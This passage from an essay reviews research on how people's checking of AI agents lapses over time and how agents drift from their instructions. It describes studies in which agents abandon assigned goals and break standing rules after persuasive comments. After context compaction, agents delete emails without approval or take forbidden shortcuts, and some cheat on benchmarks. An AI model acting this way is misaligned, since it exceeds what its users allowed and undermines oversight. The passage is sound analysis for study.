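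The late decline is open to doubt. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the earlier 17% and the later 5% come from different people, not the same people at different times. Anthropic does not say whether it randomised the command's position. If the command appeared after a fixed number of minutes, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts were the fastest to answer, and they may have been careless from the start. Picking a prompt at random within each session would not fully solve this, because only long sessions have a fifty-first prompt. A better design would assign testers in advance to see the command at, for example, the tenth or sixtieth prompt, and keep everyone working past the sixtieth.

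The testers' own files were also not at risk, so they may have accepted destructive commands that they would refuse on their own projects. It is harder, too, to judge what a command would destroy in an unfamiliar codebase. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. The experiment does not show which of these influences was stronger, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often developers protect their own projects.

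A catch rate is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, since a reviewer who refuses everything will catch every dangerous command. Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands the testers or the classifier refused in this experiment. In everyday use, people refuse about 3% of permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts about as often, a catch rate of 5% late in a session would mean they could barely tell dangerous commands from safe ones.

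Finally, Anthropic sells the product that performed better, and it published the result in the announcement that made the classifier the default. The outside vendor recorded the testers' answers, and a gap of 75 percentage points is too wide for small choices in the analysis to explain. The selection of commands could matter more, because Anthropic designed the classifier to stop destructive and irreversible actions, and a test made up of obvious examples would favour it. The experiment gives good evidence that people can approve a command they would call dangerous if they read it carefully, but weaker evidence about how much the classifier would outperform an attentive owner.

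### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell'Acqua randomised the quality of the AI, whereas every tester in Anthropic's experiment worked under the same conditions. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each and decide whom to interview for a job that required mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so every decision had a right answer. One group worked alone. The others received recommendations from an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or practically always, and their instructions stated its accuracy. The first twelve applications were practice with feedback. The results below cover the other 32 and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

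| AI assistance | Correct decisions | Score from 1 to 10 | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.08 | not applicable | 20 |
| Right about 75% of the time | 75.4% | 7.37 | 53% | 30 |
| Right about 85% of the time | 74.4% | 7.16 | 74% | 19 |
| Practically always right | 84.8% | 7.84 | 85% | 19 |

(The score combines each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence in it. The figures for the AI groups are estimates that adjust for differences between recruiters.)

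Dell'Acqua concludes that the better AI led recruiters to "fall asleep at the wheel." The evidence that they spent less time is much stronger than the evidence that they made worse decisions. The share of correct decisions differed by only one percentage point between the two imperfect AIs, which could easily be due to chance. The difference in scores is borderline statistically significant. The difference in time is clear, but the number of times recruiters clicked to reveal more of an application did not differ significantly.

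Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI also took about as long as those with no AI. So the weaker AI may have made recruiters more attentive, rather than the stronger AI making them less so.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws a different lesson from the same numbers. The AI alone would have made 85% of decisions correctly, but the recruiters who used it managed only 74%, so they lowered accuracy by overruling it too often. Collins argues that firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one. That is reasonable where the AI's accuracy is known and its errors do about as much harm as a person's. Removing people would be riskier at the wholesaler, where one payment to a forged account could cost more than hundreds of small mistakes.

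Collins notes that the two AIs were also described differently. One group read that the AI performed "very well" and made "a few mistakes", and the other that it performed "well" and made "some mistakes". The recruiters might have responded to this wording as much as to the percentages or the AI's actual behaviour. Collins doubts that a new experiment would reproduce the difference in accuracy, but is more optimistic about the difference in time. Trust and the rarity of errors also changed together, because the weaker AI erred on one application in four and the stronger one on about one in seven.

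### Tiredness or learned trust?

A decline during a session could come from fatigue or from increased trust, which can grow just as fast. In the flight simulator, trust took about 20 minutes to grow. Testers who have seen 50 harmless prompts have had time both to tire and to learn that prompts are harmless, so either could explain the fall in Anthropic's experiment.

Dell'Acqua's recruiters showed little sign of fatigue. Those working without AI made 70.9% of decisions correctly in the first half of the scored applications and 73.8% in the second, and they spent almost the same time on each half. Recruiters with the 75% AI relaxed somewhat. They spent about 12 seconds longer per application than the group without AI in the first half, but only about 8 seconds longer in the second, with no clear loss of accuracy. The whole job took about an hour, though, and results might differ over a full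 day of reviewing.

A break would help distinguish fatigue from learned trust. If people catch more dangerous commands after an hour's rest, they had been tired. If they catch as few as before, they had probably learned to expect harmless ones. An experimenter could combine this with the assigned positions described above, and show some groups one dangerous command in ten and others one in a hundred. This design would measure the effects of fatigue, learned trust and rarity in the same people doing the same work.

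Longer periods are harder to study. The simulator experiments covered two hours of work per person. The three-week study of permission warnings by Vance and colleagues found a decline that persisted after a night's sleep, but it measured habituation to repeated warnings that did not come from an agent with a track record. None of these experiments reproduces the wholesaler's situation, in which a clerk watches one agent do well for months.

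Over months, supervisors may also lose the skills they need for checking, as Bainbridge warned. Mitchell and colleagues apply her warning to AI agents but report no new experiment. The simulator studies could not have revealed this loss, because their participants had practised for only ten minutes and had little skill to lose.

### What helped

Varying the computer's reliability helped in the simulator, but the variable computer itself caught only 11.5 of 16 faults on average. A supervisor who caught 80% of the rest would bring the total to 15.1. The better steady computer caught 14 by itself, so its supervisor would have to catch 55% of the faults it missed to reach the same total. Variation would not be worthwhile with an automated system that catches 99% of faults, because it would average 15.8 without a supervisor. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that complacency could still be harmful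 at such levels if the automation then failed completely, but they did not test automation that reliable.

In a separate experiment in the 1992 report, a computer took over one of three tasks for ten minutes and then returned it. People did the task no worse afterwards than before, but the experiment did not establish whether taking turns with the computer made them better at catching its mistakes.

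Warnings and experience helped less. Participants in the 1992 reliability experiment knew from the start that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch what it missed. In the later blocks, those with the steady computer still missed most of the faults it failed to catch. Both groups had detected faults well when they did the whole job by hand, so lack of skill does not explain the misses. Professional experience gives limited protection. Becker and colleagues cite studies in which trained radiologists and airport screeners also missed more targets when targets were rare.

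Few experiments have tested accountability, and the effects were modest. Becker and colleagues describe one in which people who were video-recorded as they searched found more targets overall, but the gap between rare and common targets remained. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people also found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal, but a target's frequency still influenced them more than its reward. Neither experiment put anyone's job or professional licence at risk, so they provide little evidence about the kind of accountability that a radiologist or an accounts clerk faces.

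The low-prevalence effect also persisted when experimenters made people wait before answering, and when they used an eye tracker to show people the parts of an image they had not yet looked at. The first result suggests that software that greys out the "approve" button for a few seconds may not help much. Adding a second reviewer has had mixed results and doubles the cost.

Planted errors have done better. They make errors seem more common without making the machine any worse. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes, and a tenth of the ordinary images contained one. Adding 50 images with known targets, each followed by feedback, to 250 ordinary images raised the share of ordinary targets that the students found, and false alarms stayed rare. Wolfe and colleagues had earlier tried seven remedies and found that only bursts of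 frequent targets with feedback helped, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that those bursts also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found no advantage for planted targets over having two people screen each image.

The benefit of planting errors depends on which kind is planted. In their second experiment, Becker and colleagues had people look for either a T or an O and varied how often each appeared among the planted targets. Detection improved mainly for the letter that appeared more often. Eye tracking in a third experiment suggested a reason. People's eyes went more readily to shapes that resembled the planted targets, though they did not search more of each image. If reviewing payments works the same way, planting split invoices would help the clerk spot split invoices but would do little to help them spot a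 forged change of bank details.

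## Records and interviews from everyday use of AI agents

None of those experiments followed anyone for more than a few weeks. Programmers have been supervising AI agents for much longer, and the software they use records their decisions. On GitHub, a website where programmers develop code together, an agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that someone reviews before it becomes part of the project. The reviewer can approve it, request changes, or only comment.

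Yu and colleagues used these records to follow 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents. These people wrote 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025. The share of approvals rose from 30.1% in the early half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the late half. The gap was wider between the tenth of reviews written when reviewers had the least experience and the tenth written when they had the most.

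| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Only commented | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

(The paper gives the same fall in change requests, from 11.2% to 5.6%, for the early and late halves. Its figures for all ten tenths suggest that the fall between halves was closer to 9% to 7%.)

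More than half of the reviews only commented, and a pull request can go through several reviews before someone approves it, so the low approval rates don't mean that reviewers rejected most of the code. The growth in approvals mostly replaced comment-only reviews, which fell by nine percentage points, while change requests fell by under six.

About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest did not change. Many of the individual changes must be noise, because the typical reviewer had only 17 reviews, and one approval more or less moves the approval rate in either half of those reviews by about 12 points. But noise alone would push roughly as many people down as up. The rise is clearest for one product, GitHub's Copilot, whose reviewers' approval rate was 9.1 points higher in their late reviews. The changes for the other three agents compared were smaller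 and could be due to chance.

### Justified trust, workload or habituation

Yu and colleagues offer three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was good, so approving more of it was reasonable. They may have approved pull requests to clear a growing backlog. Or they may have become habituated and stopped looking closely. The researchers favour habituation under a growing workload, but acknowledge that they cannot rule out justified trust.

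They first checked whether the reviewers were becoming more lenient with everybody. For this they collected reviews of 6,618 pull requests that people had written in the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 37.8% of the human work and 30.7% of the agents' work. By June the figure for human work had dropped to 29.1%, about ten points below the agents'. (It dropped further in July, but there were only 207 reviews of human work that month.)

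General leniency would have raised both approval rates, so it is a poor explanation. Overloaded reviewers would presumably also approve some human work too readily, which makes workload alone less likely. However, the comparison relies on monthly averages for a whole pool of reviewers, because only 26 people had enough reviews in both periods to be compared with their own earlier records. The work may also have changed. If projects began giving their easy jobs to agents, the jobs left for people would be harder, and approvals would rise for agents and fall for people without any reviewer changing standards. The agents' pull requests stayed about the same size throughout, but size is not a reliable measure of difficulty.

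The delays are harder to interpret. People responded a median of 3.9 hours after a pull request opened in their early reviews, and 13.5 hours after in their late reviews. These delays are counted from when the agent submits its work, so they mostly measure waiting, and the records don't include how long anyone spent reading. Longer delays therefore don't rule out reflexive approval, even though someone approving by reflex might be expected to get faster. A reviewer with a backlog could leave a pull request until the next morning and then approve it in ten seconds. Delays would also grow if agents began submitting more work overnight.

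Yu and colleagues use comments as evidence of how closely reviewers read. Reviewers left 22% fewer comments on specific lines, and those whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. The researchers argue that reviewers who trusted the agents for good reasons would approve more but inspect just as thoroughly.

This argument is weaker than it looks, because the two trends are not independent pieces of evidence. Approvals tend to come with fewer comments than other reviews, since a reviewer with many objections doesn't approve. If approvals never included line comments and all other reviews still had about 1.4 each, the rise in approvals would by itself reduce the average from 1.01 comments per review to 0.81, nearly the whole observed fall. Real approvals do sometimes include comments, so the true effect would be smaller. Better code also gives a careful reader less to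 comment on. The number of comments, like the number of errors the wholesaler's clerk reports, depends both on how much is wrong and on how hard someone looks.

The study's most serious gap is that it doesn't measure code quality. The researchers tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from the effect of the date, since improvements by vendors would reach everyone at about the same time. Approval rose with experience for 65% of the reviewers they could analyse, but with the date for only 46%. This is evidence against vendor updates as the main cause, but not against the possibility that people learn which jobs an agent does well and how to describe them. A reviewer who also assigns the work would then receive better code as they gained experience, and would be right to approve more of it.

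Researchers could test this by tracking how much of the approved code later caused trouble. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) did something similar at the company that makes Claude, in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean-language summary, they compared agent-written code with code written by hand that the same person had added to the same part of the codebase in the same month. The agents' code was no more likely to be deleted or reversed later.

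This is some evidence that trust is justified, at least for Anthropic's engineers and its newer models. But people can only delete faults they notice, so the measure would miss many of the faults that weak checking lets through. It would also miss most de facto rules, because people rarely delete something that their later work depends on.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Approving each piece of work is only one way to supervise an agent. In Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, full auto-approval rose from about 20% of sessions among new users to over 40% by 750 sessions, while interruptions rose from 5% to 9% of turns. (A turn is one stretch of work, from the moment the agent starts until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.)

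In Anthropic's interpretation, experienced users still supervise the agent, but by stepping in when something goes wrong. The wholesaler's clerk could do the same by letting payments queue until evening, scanning the list, and stopping any that looked odd. This could well catch more problems than 67 separate approval boxes a week would, if the clerk does scan the list and the bank hasn't sent the money yet.

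The switch to auto-approval could explain some of the rise in interruptions. If people interrupted 1% of turns when approving each action and 21% when using auto-approval, an increase in auto-approved sessions from 20% to 40% would by itself raise the overall rate from 5% to 9%. A gap that wide would be surprising, so the switch probably accounts for only part of the rise. Comparing new and experienced users within auto-approved sessions would give a better answer.

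People also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with catching mistakes. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32% of them, the user was supplying technical context or a correction. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input however closely the user is watching.

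Different points on the curves may also represent different kinds of people. The curves cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been more willing than most to turn off approvals from the start. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each reviewer's late reviews with that reviewer's early ones.

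Data from Anthropic's own staff is better evidence that less intervention can be reasonable. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 per session to 3.3, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude did the grading here too, but if Claude Code really was failing less often, they had less to correct.

Some of the supervision comes from the agent itself. Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions help only when the agent treats an instruction as unclear. The wholesaler's agent could have asked whether two €4,000 invoices for one oven counted as routine, but nothing in its instructions marked the case as doubtful.

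### Plans, prompts and standing rules

A newer study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), shows which decisions people keep for themselves. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, but doesn't update the figures for auto-approval or interruptions. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and judged who had made them. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

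People who know more about the task also let the agent do more at a time. When a user seemed to be an expert in the subject, each message set off about 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. The experts' sessions were also about twice as likely to end in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, so longer runs don't by themselves suggest negligence. However, the classifier rated expertise partly by what users asked Claude to verify, and it judged success from the transcript, which doesn't show whether the work held up afterwards.

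Users' responses to Claude Code's requests fit this division of labour. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval but only 3% of its requests to run a particular command. A plan arrives once, in ordinary language, and concerns what the user wants, while a permission prompt may be the fortieth of the day and consist of a line of code.

Neither figure measures how carefully people read. Users may turn down a perfectly sound plan because they had something else in mind, and since most commands are harmless, a reviewer who read every prompt perfectly might also approve 97% of them. (The testers who approved most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment give some reason to doubt that this is what happens.)

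Supervising plans and leaving execution to the agent works well for many tasks, but it is a poor way to discover de facto rules. The wholesaler's manager planned for the agent to pay routine invoices. While carrying out that plan, the agent decided that a single oven could count as two routine invoices. A manager could make every planning decision at the firm without seeing that interpretation.

With standing permission rules, users see even less of what the agent executes. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written such a rule, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any command and another 43% have a broad rule for a language such as Python, but it is unclear whether these are percentages of all the users or only of those with a rule. Depending on which is meant, between about a quarter and nearly half of active command-line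 users had given the agent permission to run almost anything. In addition, 62% of users had at some time switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

These numbers come from an announcement in which Anthropic argues for replacing permission prompts with its own automated classifier, so it had a reason to present the prompts as a failure. But the rules are in people's settings files, and counting them takes less interpretation than guessing why someone responded to a prompt as they did.

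Each rule also changes what the records cover. Once a user has allowed all Python commands, Claude Code stops asking about them, and they drop out of the approval statistics. The 97% therefore describes only the prompts that people still receive. The user may have allowed these commands months ago to get past one harmless script, and the log doesn't cover the thousands run since. The February figures are dated for a similar reason. They describe people who had to choose to give up manual approval, whereas since 14 August new sessions on most individual and team plans have started with the classifier deciding, unless the user had set another default.

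### More output than anyone can read

Even a supervisor who trusted nothing would run out of hours. By August 2026, the agents that Anthropic's employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee, as Wilmers and colleagues found. (They add up the hours of agents that run side by side and assume that people work 40 hours a week.)

*Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) reports estimates, by department, of how many hours a week employees would need to read everything their agents write. Marketing and communications staff would need 12 hours, and legal and policy staff 26. Finance and accounting staff would need 43 hours, more than a normal working week. Engineers and researchers would need 424 hours, though a week has only 168. An engineer who read for 40 hours a week and did no other work would get through about 9% of the output.

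The estimate assumes that people read 250 words a minute, which is reasonable for prose but fast for code. It also covers only reading, and verification takes longer because the clerk who reads an invoice still has to find the order and compare the account numbers. On the other hand, much of what an agent writes is presumably drafts and running commentary that nobody needs to check, so the figures don't show that only 9% of the engineers' important output gets checked. But they do show that the share of output people can check has a limit unrelated to trust, and that this limit falls as people run more agents.

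Supervisors have so much to read that it matters a great deal what they choose, and the agents give them little help in choosing. One engineer whom Hochstein quotes compared the agents to small children who treat an unopened juice box as just as urgent as a bleeding finger. A supervisor therefore has to examine each request to learn whether it deserves attention, which takes time the supervisor lacks.

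*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in employees' sessions waiting for a person. This is reassuring in that the agents still stop for people, but the waiting also gives people a reason to answer quickly. An employee quoted there described "eternal pressure at Anthropic to move as fast as possible." Waiting time also doesn't measure how much people checked the agents' work, since an agent waits even when the person is at lunch.

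Employees have responded by building tools to manage their agents. The share of interactive sessions devoted to this work rose from 10% to 22%. Some staff have one agent sort other agents' requests, and some have one agent review another's output. This takes less of a person's attention, but the person then sees only what an agent selects, and someone ought to check how that agent interprets "urgent".

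Anthropic is an unusual employer because its staff build the agents they use and the company encourages them to use as many as they can. The wholesaler's clerk supervises one agent and about 67 payments a week, and could read everything. For now, a falling check rate there would need an explanation other than having too much to read.

### Why people stop checking

Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed twelve regular AI users, of whom four were undergraduates, four graduate students and four working professionals. Their average age was about 28. They used AI for programming, writing, study and finding information, so not all of them were supervising agents in the strict sense. The interviewers asked them to recall times when they had accepted an AI system's output without evaluating it carefully, what had led them to do so and whether they had noticed.

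Most of the answers seem to fit the formal models, in which people weigh the effort of checking against its expected benefit. People checked less when little was at stake, when they were short of time, when the task bored them, or when the system's repeated success made another check seem like wasted effort. The person who became "mindless" after seeing the AI do a good job described this as deciding to hand the work over. Another readily accepted the output unless the task was important, in which case they would not use it directly.

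However, participants often judged success narrowly. One would have an agent build something, try a few functions and carry on without reading the code. Another rarely looked at what the AI was doing as long as it seemed to work. This approach is sensible for visible faults but gives no protection against hidden ones. Work with hidden faults looks successful to the user, so it increases their trust in the same way that good work does.

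People could stay busy without checking the AI's work. One person described long exchanges in which they mostly answered yes or no, or told the AI that something had failed and to fix it. A log of such a session would show dozens of human contributions, even if the person had checked very little.

Some users knew they were skipping checks, and one called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Such a person would learn nothing new from a reminder to pay attention, but a well-timed reminder might help someone who realises only afterwards that they skipped a check.

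### Confident people who missed the defect

Dissanayake and colleagues then tested 36 people who knew at least some Python. Each completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two more, it was wrong and failed an automatic check, with a comment that pointed out the problem. In the other two, it had a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the check. The instructions warned that the check covered only basic functions.

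The participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did something beyond the required check, such as running the code or questioning the agent. But in 23 cases they made only general checks, like rerunning the example they had been given or asking the agent whether its code was right. One task involved a bill that ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose that, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

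In 35 cases, people's tests produced evidence of the defect. In five of those cases, they looked at the evidence but didn't understand it.

Participants were usually confident in the code even when they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 failed cases, they rated their confidence that it met all the requirements at four or five out of five. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents did not help participants fix more defects. If that holds elsewhere, the experience that made Yu and colleagues' reviewers more approving may not have made them better at finding faults.

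People in the interviews said that a visible failure restored their attention, as the invented citation did for one of them. In the laboratory, however, participants caught about 40% of silent defects whether or not they had already encountered a visible failure. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after the failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This might suggest that a single success can undo the effect of a failure, but the 11 cases came from just six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty.

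Feedback on their own results, which the wholesaler's clerk doesn't get, may have helped participants more. Halfway through, the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had turned out, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. More of their checks targeted something that could actually be wrong, though they didn't check more often. One participant, who had felt sure of all three solutions but failed a task, began to suspect "a trap in the questions." Practice could account for some of the improvement, since everyone had also had three tasks to learn how the study worked.

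### What leaves no trace

Careful checking can leave almost no trace in a log. In tasks where participants fixed a silent defect, they spent 62% of the time without typing, compared with 43% in tasks where they missed it. They also took almost twice as long, averaging 10.8 minutes rather than 5.8. They were presumably reading or thinking during the pauses, but a system that counts clicks and keystrokes could not distinguish this from being away from the computer. Typing speed and the distance they moved the cursor made no difference, and eye tracking and heart-rate measurements were no better as signs of careful checking.

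The GitHub records also don't show how carefully someone checked the work. A reviewer who spends half an hour on a pull request, finds nothing wrong and approves it leaves the same entry as one who approves it without opening the files. The records would also omit tests run on the reviewer's own computer and questions put to a colleague in person. Reviewers may therefore do either more or less checking than the records suggest.

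Interviews can recover some of this, but only the part that people noticed and remember. Dissanayake and colleagues asked for occasions when someone had failed to check, so twelve people's answers cannot show how common such failures are. The participants who missed a defect while feeling confident would probably have sincerely told an interviewer that they had checked the code.

Participants also rated how thoroughly they had checked each piece of work. These ratings were informative when compared within one person's work, but not between people. Of the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, ten rated themselves more thorough on the one they caught. Asking the clerk which payments got less attention than usual may therefore be more useful than asking whether the payments were correct.

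Clerks could not report errors they had not noticed, even if they answered honestly. Dissanayake and colleagues could count the missed defects because they had planted the defects themselves. Nobody knows how many defects the 11,429 GitHub reviews could have found.

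## Tests of how AI agents' behaviour shifts over long use

Researchers plant defects in an agent's work to test how well people check it. To test whether the agent itself changes, they give it a known instruction, let it work for a long stretch, and record when it stops following the instruction. Most of these tests date from 2026, and nearly all use simulated work.

### Losing hold of a goal

At every step, an AI agent's language model works from its context, which is a running record of its instructions, the messages and documents it has received, and its own past actions. Late in a long run, the original instruction may be a few lines in a record as long as a novel, and much of the rest shows the agent's earlier behaviour.

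Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions, and no stock served both goals. Over 30 simulated quarters, the agent also received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal, though none contained an order to switch. The drift score is how far the share of available money invested as instructed falls below the share in a run without this pressure. If the share is 80% without the pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

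All four models drifted. They scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when simply told to maximise profits, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when told to minimise emissions. Drift fell sharply when the researchers added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other, so ambiguity in the simpler instructions probably caused some of the measured drift. A human fund manager told only to maximise profits might also give some weight to an email about polluted groundwater.

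In a harder version, agents had instructions to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size and then return to cutting emissions. The longer the first phase lasted, the more they drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still followed its instructions almost entirely after 64 steps, which took more than 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Agents were more likely to fail to sell their old investments than to buy the wrong new ones.

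Length alone did not seem to cause the drift. Most of it disappeared when Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with one meaningless message of the same length. When they replaced the agent's own earlier replies with random text, the agent did worse the more random replies it had seen. This suggests that agents tend to continue whatever pattern they find in their context, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. If this explanation is right, an agent's unchecked guesses also become examples for it to copy.

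### Newer models and inherited drift

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with models released in 2025. GPT-4o mini drifted again, but all the newer models kept to their goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations.

The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini partway through a run in which it had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept pursuing the wrong goal. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but struggled to act on it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original instruction, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a longer version with a change of goal. Several other models spent new money correctly but kept the old investments, so correcting an agent may require separate instructions for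 new work and for work already done.

Rewriting the original instruction did not always work either. After 15 steps, Menon and colleagues replaced the profit goal with the emissions goal in the agent's standing instructions, without announcing the change in a message. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch to the new goal, but the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched.

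These failures depend on the task. When agents had to rank emergency-room patients instead of trading stocks, most models recovered well from GPT-4o mini's mistakes. Every takeover in the basic stock-trading version started from the same GPT-4o mini run, so the results may partly reflect peculiarities of that run.

### Rules that wear away

Coding agents often read a file of standing instructions before they start work. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents would keep following a rule in such a file over 12 programming tasks, when comments in the code argued against it. When the rule was to favour speed over repeated security checks, GPT-5 mini broke it in none of the ten runs at first, but in all ten by the ninth task. When the rule favoured security instead, the model drifted little.

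Saebo and colleagues conclude that agents drift more readily towards values they hold strongly, such as security and privacy, but Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy, and Claude Haiku 4.5 rarely broke the speed rule. The agents also saw more arguments with each task, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a long session from that of repeated persuasion. Some comments were worded as mandatory notices that took effect immediately. An agent that obeyed one may have been following what looked like a newer order, which is a different failure from forgetting the old one.

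AI agents may stop following prohibitions sooner than they stop following other rules. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in the worst case, Mistral Large 3's compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 20% at turn 25, while its compliance with rules that required an action stayed at 100%. This could happen because agents copy their earlier replies. An agent that must begin every reply with a status line creates another example to copy each time it complies, whereas complying with a prohibition creates none.

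### When software shortens the context

When a long task outgrows the context window, the software running the agent has a model summarise the work so far, and the agent continues from the summary. Developers call this context compaction. The agent can reread any files it has saved, but it loses any instruction given only in conversation unless the summary includes it.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents programming tasks with three rules against cheating, such as not going online. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and the tenth left out about two, even though the summary instructions called for constraints. Each summary draws on the one before, so a lost rule seldom returns. GPT-5.3-Codex left out an average of 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and Claude Opus 4.6 left out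 0.51.

Summaries also drop instructions from real users. In 44 coding sessions, they kept 81% of the 269 instructions given. They dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Test scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed when the researchers made the software summarise more often, so a user who judges the agent by whether the program works may never notice the lost instructions.

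An agent that has lost a rule won't necessarily break it. In the experiments by Salle and colleagues, agents began cheating before the first summary, so lost rules could not have started the cheating. Three other tests link the loss of rules more directly to an agent's later behaviour.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told an agent built on the model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but wait for approval before deleting any. The agent deleted nothing before its context was full. After the software had summarised the context and the user had sent a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 of 100 sessions. The agent broke the rule in two of the 25 sessions where the summary kept it (8%), and in 28 of the 75 where the summary lost it (37%).

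Repeating the rule right after the summary reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The remaining deletions may have occurred because some summaries had already redescribed the job as deleting emails. The message to continue came only after the summary, so it could explain part of the original rise in deletions.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, avoided that problem by making the same forbidden request with and without compaction. Seven models obeyed every rule while they had the full context, but broke 30% of them after compaction. When the summary kept a rule, they never broke it. Violations of a company's own rules, such as a ban on purchases above $100, rose by 50 percentage points, compared with six points for rules that models tend to follow anyway, such as not revealing secrets. The wholesaler's €5,000 limit is also a company rule that a model could not guess.

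The model that writes the summary can affect rule-breaking more than the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke 7% of company rules when it worked from its own summaries but 53% when it worked from DeepSeek's. Compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, a block of permanent instructions that the software did not summarise. Violations rose by 50 points when the rule was in a user's message and by 45 points when it was in a saved memory. Chen's summaries were deliberately short, and longer ones preserved more rules, so the 30% is a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary use.

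In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed the limits from some summaries to see how agents would behave without them. Five models worked on four tasks, such as restoring a faulty software service, in which they could take a forbidden shortcut. They took it in 87% of runs when the summary omitted the limits and in none when it included them. The researchers chose these tasks because they had produced many violations in an earlier experiment, so the rate would probably be lower elsewhere. It was 62% across all ten tasks in that experiment.

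Ying and colleagues call the result a loss of control, but the agent isn't defying anyone; it behaves like a new employee who was never told that a manager has to approve the repair. The experiment did not measure how often ordinary summaries lose such limits, but Salle and colleagues did.

### Memory from one session to the next

Many agents also save notes or records of past work for later sessions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes agents that store interactions with good feedback and retrieve the most similar ones for each new task. If such a system counts a lack of complaints as good feedback, it will store unchecked guesses alongside good decisions.

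Memories from harmless tasks can make an agent less safe. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), researchers let agents build up such memories and tested their safety every 20 steps. Attempts to make the agents act unsafely soon succeeded more often. The success rate then levelled off without returning to its starting point, and safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps.

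The change can also be sudden. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) describes a simulated customer-service agent that behaved safely until round 60 of 100, when its safety collapsed, so an inspection at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. The paper also reports that agents could reuse simple shortcuts from memory because those shortcuts had often coincided with success.

Both studies measured whether agents behaved safely, not whether they followed a de facto rule. But such a rule could form in the same way, if an agent stores a past action and reuses it because it seemed to work.

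### How one guess becomes a rule

Suppose the kitchen equipment wholesaler also lets its agent handle customers who pay late. The manager tells the agent to be flexible about late fees with regular customers.

| Week | What happens |
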